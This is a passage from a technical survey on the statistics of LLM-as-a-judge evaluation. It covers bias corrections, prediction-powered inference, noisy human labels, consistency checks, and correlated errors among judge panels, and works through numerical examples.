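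In practice the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected score, which is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of answers without human labels, Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the calibration sample, and J is Youden's J, the denominator of the correction. With 1,000 unlabelled answers and a random calibration sample of 200, the 95% interval around 71.4% is about ±7.7 points. Because J is squared, halving it would make the interval at least twice as wide if the terms in the square brackets stayed the same. A larger n shrinks only the first of those terms.

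Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a judge of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of θ. They then estimated the win rates of six chatbots on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human votes as the ground truth. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

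They also give an example in which about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but this does not hold in general. The judge in the example passes 30% of items and has a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected score is exactly zero and the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero. If the same judge passed 50% of items, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take nearly 900 labels.

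A tester can get by with fewer labels by choosing the mix of good and bad answers. Lee and colleagues start with about 10 of each and use the judge's error rates on those to decide how to split the rest. For the medical judge, their rule gives about 125 good answers and 75 bad ones out of 200. But a tester has to label answers to find out which are good, so getting the right mix may take as many extra labels as it saves.

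### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the physicians' labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the 200 answers are a random sample, the share that the physicians passed is also an estimate of θ. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from that estimate and uses the judge to improve it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed a version that adjusts how heavily it relies on the judge. For a pass rate, it works as follows:

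1. Physicians label a random sample of answers. Suppose they pass 73% of the 200.
2. The judge scores the same 200 answers and passes 71%.
3. The judge scores the 1,000 unlabelled answers and passes 70%.
4. The judge's pass rate is one point higher in the sample than in the larger set, which suggests that the sample was slightly too good.
5. The tester lowers the physicians' 73% by a fraction λ of that point.

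As a formula,

estimate = human pass rate in sample + λ × (judge's pass rate in larger set − judge's pass rate in sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original PPI and an estimate of 72%, while setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out and gives 73%. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the estimate's variance, which is about 0.57 for the medical judge and gives 72.4%. A consistently harsh or lenient judge doesn't distort the estimate, because its bias appears in both pass rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

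The three approaches make very different use of the same 200 labels. If 71.4% of answers are truly good, their 95% intervals are approximately:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Physicians' labels alone | ±6.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points |

Ignoring the judge is better here than using it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Even with unlimited unlabelled answers and the best mix of good and bad calibration answers, the corrected estimate would need about 8% more physician labels to match an estimate from physician labels alone. In large samples, PPI++ can't be worse than using the labels alone, because it can set λ to zero and ignore the judge. In small samples, estimating λ adds some error.

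PPI++ is stricter, however, in requiring the labelled and unlabelled answers to come from the same distribution. Suppose the calibration sample comes from an older version of the assistant that gave good answers only half the time. The judge would have passed 55% of that version's answers. With λ = 1, the estimate for the new version is 50% + (70% − 55%) = 65%, which is more than six points too low, and a smaller λ would make it lower still. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 71.4%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

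### Reusing one calibration sample for two models

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. They say it can be reused on a new set of answers if the judge's verdict depends on the true label in the same way as in the labelled set. A company could then label one assistant's answers and use them to correct the scores of every later assistant.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the condition on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The answer key gave each model's true accuracy. A third of the questions formed the calibration sample, and the shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only.

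The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
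| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it 21.8 points behind.

The cause was a difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. A correction based on Qwen's answers assumes that the judge almost never rejects a correct answer, so it counts nearly all of Gemma 3's rejected answers as wrong. Fiedler derives the resulting bias in the score of model A when the labels come from model B:

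bias = [θ_A × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ_A) × (difference in specificity)] / J_B.

The differences are A's rate minus B's. For Gemma 3 in biology, the formula gives about −46 points, which would make a true accuracy of 77% appear to be 31%.

When two models share a calibration sample, the correction divides the raw gap by J to undo the shrinkage that Collot and colleagues describe. In biology this gives −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign, so the judge had already ranked the models wrongly, and the shared correction made the gap more than two and a half times larger. PPI++ doesn't avoid this problem. Fiedler proves that for PPI++ to estimate one model's accuracy from another's labels without bias, λ must equal 1/J, which makes the estimate identical to Rogan–Gladen.

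He recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. In biology this check would have exposed the problem, since J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma 3. In math the values were 0.52 and 0.40. The interval for the difference, −0.25 to +0.02, included zero but also differences large enough to matter, and the shared correction still produced a spurious lead for Qwen.

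PPI++ got the direction right in biology, but its interval missed the true lead. Fiedler treats this as a sign that no method is fully reliable when the judge is poor. The random split of the questions into calibration and test sets is a more likely explanation. His published error rates are consistent with 46 wrong answers by Gemma 3 and 76 by Qwen among the 239 calibration questions. That would give Gemma a lead of 12.6 points on those questions, compared with 4.8 on the test questions. A poor judge gives PPI++ little information to correct such an unlucky sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals had close to the intended coverage even at low J. Its intervals for math, law and engineering all contained the true difference.

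The J values may also understate how good the biology judges were. Fiedler asked them whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the key recorded only whether the final option was right. If Gemma 3 often reached the right option through poor reasoning, a judge that correctly rejected that reasoning would have a lower measured sensitivity.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the human labels as true. Suppose instead that a physician passes 95% of good answers and rejects 90% of bad ones, and that her mistakes are independent of the judge's. The judge's real sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9 and 0.8. The table shows what a tester would measure by comparing the judge with the physician.

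| Truly positive answers | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Apparent J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The judge's apparent error rates change with the share of positive answers, as they did for the script that checked referrals. The judge's apparent sensitivity falls from 0.87 when 70% of answers are positive to 0.31 when 2% are.

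The counts explain why. Suppose "positive" means that an answer deserves a 10, and 20 of 1,000 answers do. The physician gives a 10 to 19 of them, and also to 98 of the 980 that do not deserve it. So 98 of her 117 top ratings, or 84%, are wrong. The judge also gives a 10 to about 17 of the 19 real 10s and, by chance, to about 20 of the other 98. It therefore agrees with about 37 of her 117 top ratings, or 31%. The tester would conclude that the judge misses more than two thirds of outstanding answers, when it finds nine in ten.

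More labels of the same kind would only make the tester more confident of the wrong figure. For rare outputs, the reference labels need very high specificity. Even if the physician wrongly gave a 10 to only 1% of ordinary answers, the judge's apparent sensitivity would be 0.66. Repeated ratings help more. If three physicians rate every answer and the tester keeps only those that all three call outstanding, about 18 answers remain, of which 95% are truly outstanding. The judge's apparent sensitivity on these is 0.86. This works only if the physicians err independently.

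Noisy labels also distort the corrected pass rate. In the 2% case, the judge passes 21.4% of answers. Applying Rogan–Gladen with the apparent error rates from the same population gives 11.7%, which is the share the physician calls outstanding and nearly six times the true share. Using the apparent rates from the 70% case gives −11%. Human error therefore breaks the condition for reusing error rates, even when the judge behaves identically in both sets.

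### Correcting for human error

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to recover the judge's true error rates if the human ones are known. Let x be the share of all answers that are positive and that the judge passes, and y the share that are negative and that the judge passes. Let a be the share that both the judge and the physician pass, and b the share that only the judge passes. Then

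a = 0.95x + 0.10y,

b = 0.05x + 0.90y.

The four coefficients form a matrix of the physician's correct and incorrect verdicts. The tester observes a and b and inverts the matrix to get x and y:

x = (0.90a − 0.10b) / 0.85,

y = (0.95b − 0.05a) / 0.85.

In the 2% case, a is 3.67% and b is 17.73%, so x is 1.8% and y is 19.6%. The physician passes 11.7% of all answers, and correcting that figure for her errors gives (0.117 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 2%. The judge's sensitivity is therefore 1.8/2, or 0.9, and its specificity is 1 − 19.6/98, or 0.8.

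The correction requires the judge's and the physician's errors to be independent given the true label, so that among answers with the same label, those that mislead the physician are no more likely than the others to mislead the judge. Fluent but mistaken answers probably violate this requirement, since they may mislead both. The result is very sensitive to the violation when positives are rare. If the judge passes 25% of the 98 answers that the physician overrated, instead of 20%, and its overall specificity stays the same, the formula gives an impossible sensitivity of 1.19.

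Small errors in the physician's assumed specificity matter just as much. Assuming 0.91 instead of 0.90 lowers the judge's estimated sensitivity to 0.65, while assuming 0.89 raises it to 1.88. To estimate her specificity with a standard error of half a percentage point, the tester would need about 3,600 ordinary answers whose true quality was already certain. The matrix correction is useful for ordinary pass rates but can seldom produce reliable estimates at the top of the scale.

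Choi and colleagues note that a single noisy label per answer does not generally determine the true accuracy if the human error rates are unknown. Ilia and Aziz handle this uncertainty with a Bayesian model that gives each answer an unknown probability of being correct and each judge an unknown sensitivity and specificity, then estimates a range of plausible values for all of them. But in ten of their twelve combinations of dataset and model, only one person labelled each answer, so the ranges for those combinations depend heavily on the Bayesian model's assumptions. Some related models use no trusted labels.

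### How many labels a judge can save

Even with perfect human labels, there is a limit on how far a judge can stretch them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, compare the judge-assisted estimate with one based on labels alone. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts and the true labels, using the judge is worth at most multiplying the number of labels by

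1 / (1 − ρ²).

However many unlabelled answers are available, this limit holds for every unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels and does not model how they depend on the question. PPI++ with the best λ reaches the limit with enough unlabelled answers.

Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's rate of agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it is judging. Such a judge can at best double the value of the labels. These conditions are likely to hold when an existing model judges a newer and better one on tasks that are as hard to judge as to do. A judge with an answer key or useful tools may exceed this limit, because its task is then much easier than the model's.

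The limit becomes tighter as the assistant improves. These are the figures for the medical judge, whose sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.9 and 0.8:

| Good answers | Judge's agreement with the truth | ρ² | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4% | 87% | 0.48 | 191 labels |
| 90% | 89% | 0.31 | 145 labels |
| 98% | 90% | 0.10 | 111 labels |

When almost every answer is good, agreement is slightly higher, but the judge has almost no value. Most of its rejections are mistakes, so they carry little information about which answers are bad.

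Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can have a bias of up to 15 points in either direction, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points. On yes-or-no questions, a judge can reverse the order of models that are strictly better than itself. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One model answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, and another answers the same 80 and 10 others. The judge marks each model's extra correct answers wrong and its wrong answers right, so it gives the first model 95 and the second 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

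On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models. They had eight models judge one another's MMLU-Pro answers and calculated whether the Rogan–Gladen correction would need fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly. It did for only 6 of the 56 pairs, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images. The best case was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct checking would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as the correction. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, the correction would have needed four times as many labels as direct checking, even though the judge was 84% accurate.

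These ratios apply to Rogan–Gladen, which can do worse than labels alone. PPI++ would have avoided losses that large. In other respects the ratios are optimistic, because Choi and colleagues assumed unlimited judgments and the best possible mix of correct and incorrect calibration answers. When they included the cost of running the judge, the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

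A model's own confidence can reduce the number of labels needed, even without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by the confidence it had reported, then sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, whereas a simple random sample would have given about 2.8. The confidence figures did not need to be accurate, because they only determined the grouping. Sampling the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most answers belonged to a few large groups.

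### Advice on panels and sample sizes

Labels can also help combine several judges. In May 2026, Li's *Calibrate, Don't Curate* compared the usual advice, which is to keep the most accurate judges and drop the rest, with keeping the whole panel and calibrating its combined verdict. Over 100 random splits, Li used half of each benchmark to learn how reliable each judge was and to adjust the panel's probabilities, then tested the result on the other half. The measure was log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer), where lower is better.

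| Benchmark | Judges in the full panel | Log loss, full panel | Log loss, five most accurate judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Weak judges can help because their errors may follow a pattern. On a choice between two answers, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, if the tester knows to reverse its verdicts. Disagreement from weak judges can also show that a question is difficult and lower the panel's confidence appropriately. Dropping weak judges sometimes improved the panel's raw accuracy, so Li's advice applies when the tester needs reliable probabilities and has labels to calibrate them.

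Li proves that adding a judge can't increase the best achievable loss when error rates are known. The proof assumes that judges err independently given the correct answer, which is doubtful for 174 reward models with similar training. Li therefore repeated the comparison after removing related judges, and the full panel kept its advantage.

The losses are also too low for more than a few labels to be wrong at random. If even 1% were, no method could achieve a log loss below 0.056. Either the benchmarks' labels are nearly perfect, or the calibrated panels have learned to predict the label errors or some regularity in how the benchmarks store the labels. With noisier labels, calibrated panels would learn to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes.

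*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most specific advice for small studies. Its free software package, evalstats, applies PPI corrections to common statistical tests and reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if its squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, judges at these thresholds would save at most 40% and 20% of the labels, respectively. The medical judge would pass the upper threshold when 71.4% of answers are good and fall below the lower one when 98% are.

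Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even after a study has shown that the judge agrees closely with people. In his simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge has little random error, so a small bias in favour of one system easily becomes statistically significant.

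The minimum of 15 labels is for estimating averages, and Arawjo bases it only loosely on simulations. Fifteen labels are far too few for studying rare outputs. If 2% of answers are outstanding, a random sample would need about 750 labelled answers to include 15 outstanding ones.

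## Checks that need no reference labels: consistency, known changes and agreement among judges

Trusted labels for the best and worst outputs are expensive, and nobody can supply them for some outputs. Without them, a tester can still compare a judge's verdicts with one another, with its verdicts on deliberately altered answers, or with other judges' verdicts.

### Repeated runs and swapped order

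The simplest check is to have a judge score the same answer several times. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small local models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively. Llama was more consistent but further from the human scores, which it exceeded by 23 points on average.

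Noise in the human labels can't explain these low correlations, because pairs of the nine raters correlated at 0.967 on average. That is remarkably high for ratings of open-ended text, possibly because the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and many of them may have been obviously bad.

Swapping the order of two answers is a more demanding check. If the medical judge prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. Norman and colleagues' most repeatable judge had the worst position bias, so a judge can pass the repeatability check and still fail this one.

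Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a test called Sage from such contradictions. Thirteen models compared six answers to each of 650 questions. Six answers make 15 pairs, and each judge saw every pair in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. Feng and colleagues then calculated two figures:

- the share of pairs on which the two orders gave contradictory verdicts;
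- the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to fit a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

If the six answers have a true ranking, the judge made at least as many errors as the second figure. In the easy version of the test, the answers came from six models of clearly different ability. In the hard version, they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the judge faced a choice like the one in best-of-N sampling.

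| Judge | Contradictory pairs, easy | Contradictory pairs, hard | Minimum errors in 30 verdicts, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 |

Feng and colleagues write in their summary that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but their results for GPT-5-Chat are much worse.

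Nearly all the errors in the last column come from swapping the order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory verdicts on an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs per question (25%), and each of these pairs needs at least one change. Making all the verdicts fit a ranking took only about 0.3 more changes.

The minimum number of errors can be far below the true number. It is 14% of verdicts for Gemini, but it would be zero for a judge that always chose the longer answer, however many of those choices were wrong. The minimum is also valid only if a true ranking exists. When two answers are good in different ways and either preference is reasonable, a judge that has to pick one may change its verdict without making a mistake that matters.

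Across the 13 models, the two figures had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.88 with error rates on labelled RewardBench 2 questions. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the correlations may show little more than stronger models doing better on both tests. Making a particular judge more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), for example, having judges reason step by step before comparing two answers raised their accuracy but made their rankings less consistent.

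Feng and colleagues made judges more consistent by having them write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair, which reduced contradictory pairs by 16.1%. A medical judge whose criteria included an outdated dose limit would probably become more consistent too, but it would reject the same correct answers every time.

They also tested 20 graduate students on 50 questions and found contradictions on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. However, different students saw the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people and can't show whether one careful person would be more or less consistent than Gemini.

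### Preferences that go in a circle

A judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the answers have a true order, at least one of these verdicts is wrong. Two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles, so a judge that picked each winner at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of summary triples formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. They conclude that inconsistency is widespread despite the low overall rates.

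Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a low rate of cycles can affect many documents. At Llama 3.1 70B's rate of 0.8%, cycles scattered at random would affect about 36% of documents, close to the observed 33%. Mistral Small's cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. At its rate of 4.1%, random scattering would affect about 90% of documents, but only 50% had cycles. One document had cycles in 17 of its 56 triples, more than coin tosses would produce on average. A tester could send such a document to a person for review.

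Removing the cycles did not improve agreement with people. Gupta and Kumar reversed the fewest verdicts needed to get a consistent ranking, then compared it with the human ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.07 higher than with simple win counts for one judge, 0.07 lower for another and the same for two. With eight systems to rank, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 0.07.

Cycles are more common when the outputs are nearly equal. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models compared were clearly different in ability, and for 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every case, close to what random choices would produce. So a high rate can come from a weak judge or from answers that are nearly equal in quality.

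These cycles matter for leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed baseline, because the ranking can change with the baseline. When Xu and colleagues compared all the models with each other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.950 to 0.964.

Reward models that score each answer separately cannot fail this check or the swapped-order check, because their scores can always be put in order, even when they measure the wrong thing.

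### Questions with logically linked answers

The same idea works for any set of questions whose correct answers constrain each other. If a judge rates a piece of advice as safe for all adults but unsafe for adults with kidney disease, a tester can spot the contradiction without knowing whether the advice is safe.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for systems whose decisions are too good for people to grade. Their rule has the form

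P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …),

where P is a relation between the inputs and Q is a relation that must then hold between the correct outputs. If the model's outputs violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal which.

Consistency checks have found errors in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights does not change who is winning. But Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in about 180 of 200,000 such positions (0.09%). In a position from a real game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

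Leela's play shows that a system can fail these checks and still be excellent on average. The failures were also hard to eliminate, since letting Leela search eight times as much reduced them by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to look for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random inputs is a poor guide to how many failures a targeted search would find.

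Language models made simpler mistakes. GPT-4's forecasts of sporting records sometimes got worse from one year to the next, which is impossible for a record. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history.

### Edits with a known effect

Consistency checks can't catch a judge that always gives the same answer. To do that, a tester has to change the output in a way that should change the verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two rates:

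- *invariance*, the share of harmless edits, such as rewording, after which the verdict stays the same;
- *sensitivity to real changes*, the share of edits that alter the correct verdict after which the judge's verdict changes.

Chen and colleagues report a judge's invariance and its sensitivity to real changes separately, because averaging the two rates would give 0.5 to two kinds of useless judge. One returns 7 for everything, so its invariance is 1 and its sensitivity is 0. The other changes its verdict after any edit, so its invariance is 0 and its sensitivity is 1.

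One study edited scientific claims to test whether seven judges could tell when a claim went beyond its evidence. Suppose a trial found that a drug may lower blood pressure in older patients. One kind of edit widens the claim's scope by changing "older patients" to "all patients". Another strengthens the claim by changing "may lower" to "definitely lowers". Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict.

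The researchers converted the seven judges' graded scores into verdicts, using cut-offs that kept invariance (the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged) at 0.90 or higher. On average, invariance was 94.5%, but verdicts changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. That is still about six times the rate for harmless edits, so the judges did respond to meaning. All seven were better at noticing wider scope than stronger commitment, by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

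The strict cut-offs account for some of the missed changes. A judge may lower its score from 8 to 7 after a real change and still give the same verdict.

Testing a judge with known edits requires some labels, but they are easier to obtain than ratings of quality. A general practitioner may be unable to score an outstanding answer about a rare metabolic disorder, yet she can be sure that multiplying a safe dose by ten makes the answer worse. Known edits can therefore test a judge on excellent answers, but they mostly test whether it notices faults, because few people can reliably improve such answers. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a good assistant makes on its own.

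A judge can gain some agreement with the labels in ordinary test sets without assessing quality. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features alone, and these reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, including 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. In RewardBench, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs. Careful edits also avoid this problem, because they can change the meaning while leaving the length and style almost untouched.

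### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

With three or more judges, a tester can estimate each one's accuracy without any labels, provided that their errors are independent. The usual method is a model that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives every item a hidden true label and every judge a table of error rates. Fitting it works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each item's label.
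2. Estimate each judge's error rates from those guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

A simple case shows why this can succeed. Suppose half the medical answers are good, and three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with the same error rate on good and bad answers. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

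agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Judges 1 and 2 agree on 0.74 of the answers, judges 1 and 3 on 0.66, and judges 2 and 3 on 0.62. To work backwards, write c = 2a − 1 for each judge. The formula then becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂.

The three agreement rates give c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Therefore

c₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64,

so c₁ is 0.8 and judge 1's accuracy is 0.9. The other two follow in the same way. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce identical agreement rates, so the tester also has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

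Now suppose judges 1 and 2 share some errors. Their accuracies are still 0.9 and 0.8, but both are wrong on 7.5% of answers instead of 2%, which raises their agreement from 0.74 to 0.85.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Estimate when errors are independent | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Estimate when judges 1 and 2 share errors | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

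The calculation counts the shared errors as extra evidence of skill, which makes the independent judge look worse. The data can't reveal this problem, because three accuracies can fit these three agreement rates exactly. Adding a fourth judge would help. Four judges have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so errors shared by only two of them would usually make the fit worse. But if all four judges prefer longer answers, the hidden label that best explains their agreement may be "longer", in which case the model will estimate how accurately each judge detects length.

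Estimating the tables of error rates also takes a lot of data, because a judge on a five-point scale has 25 cells in its table. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses five parameters per judge instead. On all 1,600 SummEval summaries, Dawid–Skene and AGORA did equally well, with rank correlations of about 0.56 with human ratings. On samples of 50, Dawid–Skene's correlation fell to 0.529, barely above the 0.526 for a plain average of the judges, while AGORA's was 0.550. The gain is modest, and AGORA still assumes that the judges' errors are independent given an item's quality.

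### Pass or fail, and finer scales

Ranking systems is easier than measuring their accuracy. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that with two score levels, a judge's pass rates rank systems correctly if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. The true pass rates generally remain unknown. Error rates were not the same for every system in Fiedler's biology test, so this condition needs checking.

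With three or more levels, even unlimited data may not determine the order. Suppose a judge rates two assistants' answers poor, fair or excellent.

| | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, judge's ratings | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Assistant B, judge's ratings | 30% | 40% | 30% |

If the judge marks half of all excellent answers down to fair and makes no other errors, 40% of A's answers and 60% of B's are truly excellent. On a scale from 1 for poor to 3 for excellent, A's true average is 2.2 and B's is 2.3, so B is better. If the judge instead marks half of all poor answers up to fair, the true averages are 1.8 and 1.7, and A is better. The judge's ratings are the same in both cases, so to choose between the assistants, a tester has to know how the judge behaves at the ends of the scale, where labels are hardest to get.

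### How far judges share their errors

In practice, judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 MNLI items, each with labels from 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

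where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For this panel it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2.

All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and the human majority agreed with them on 90.9% of these. Judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right on 99.99%. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of all items, almost the same as its best member. With independent errors, it would have been right on about 94%. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap on any dataset Kohli tried.

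A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The calculation is still wrong, because it treats agreement among all nine judges as near-certainty about a single label.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that stronger judges can share more of their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had an error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were 91% to 93% accurate on RewardBench 2, but their error correlation was 0.56. That is higher than the 0.46 correlation that raised one estimate to 0.98 in the three-judge example above.

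Wrong reference labels can cause the same pattern. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random and the judges' real errors are independent. Judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would also show an error correlation of about 0.56, because they would usually be marked wrong together on the mislabeled items. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels and found little effect, but they did this with the ten weaker judges, whose own errors are frequent enough to hide the effect of a few wrong labels.

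Li's results suggest that far fewer than 5% of RewardBench 2's labels are wrong at random, so the three strong judges probably share real errors there. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the judges matched only 71% of the labels, and their disagreements with the labels were correlated at 0.60. We can't tell from these figures whether the judges or the labels were wrong.

Adding weaker judges to a panel made its errors more independent but did not make its majority verdict more accurate than that of the three best judges. Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five small ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of RewardBench 2 pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

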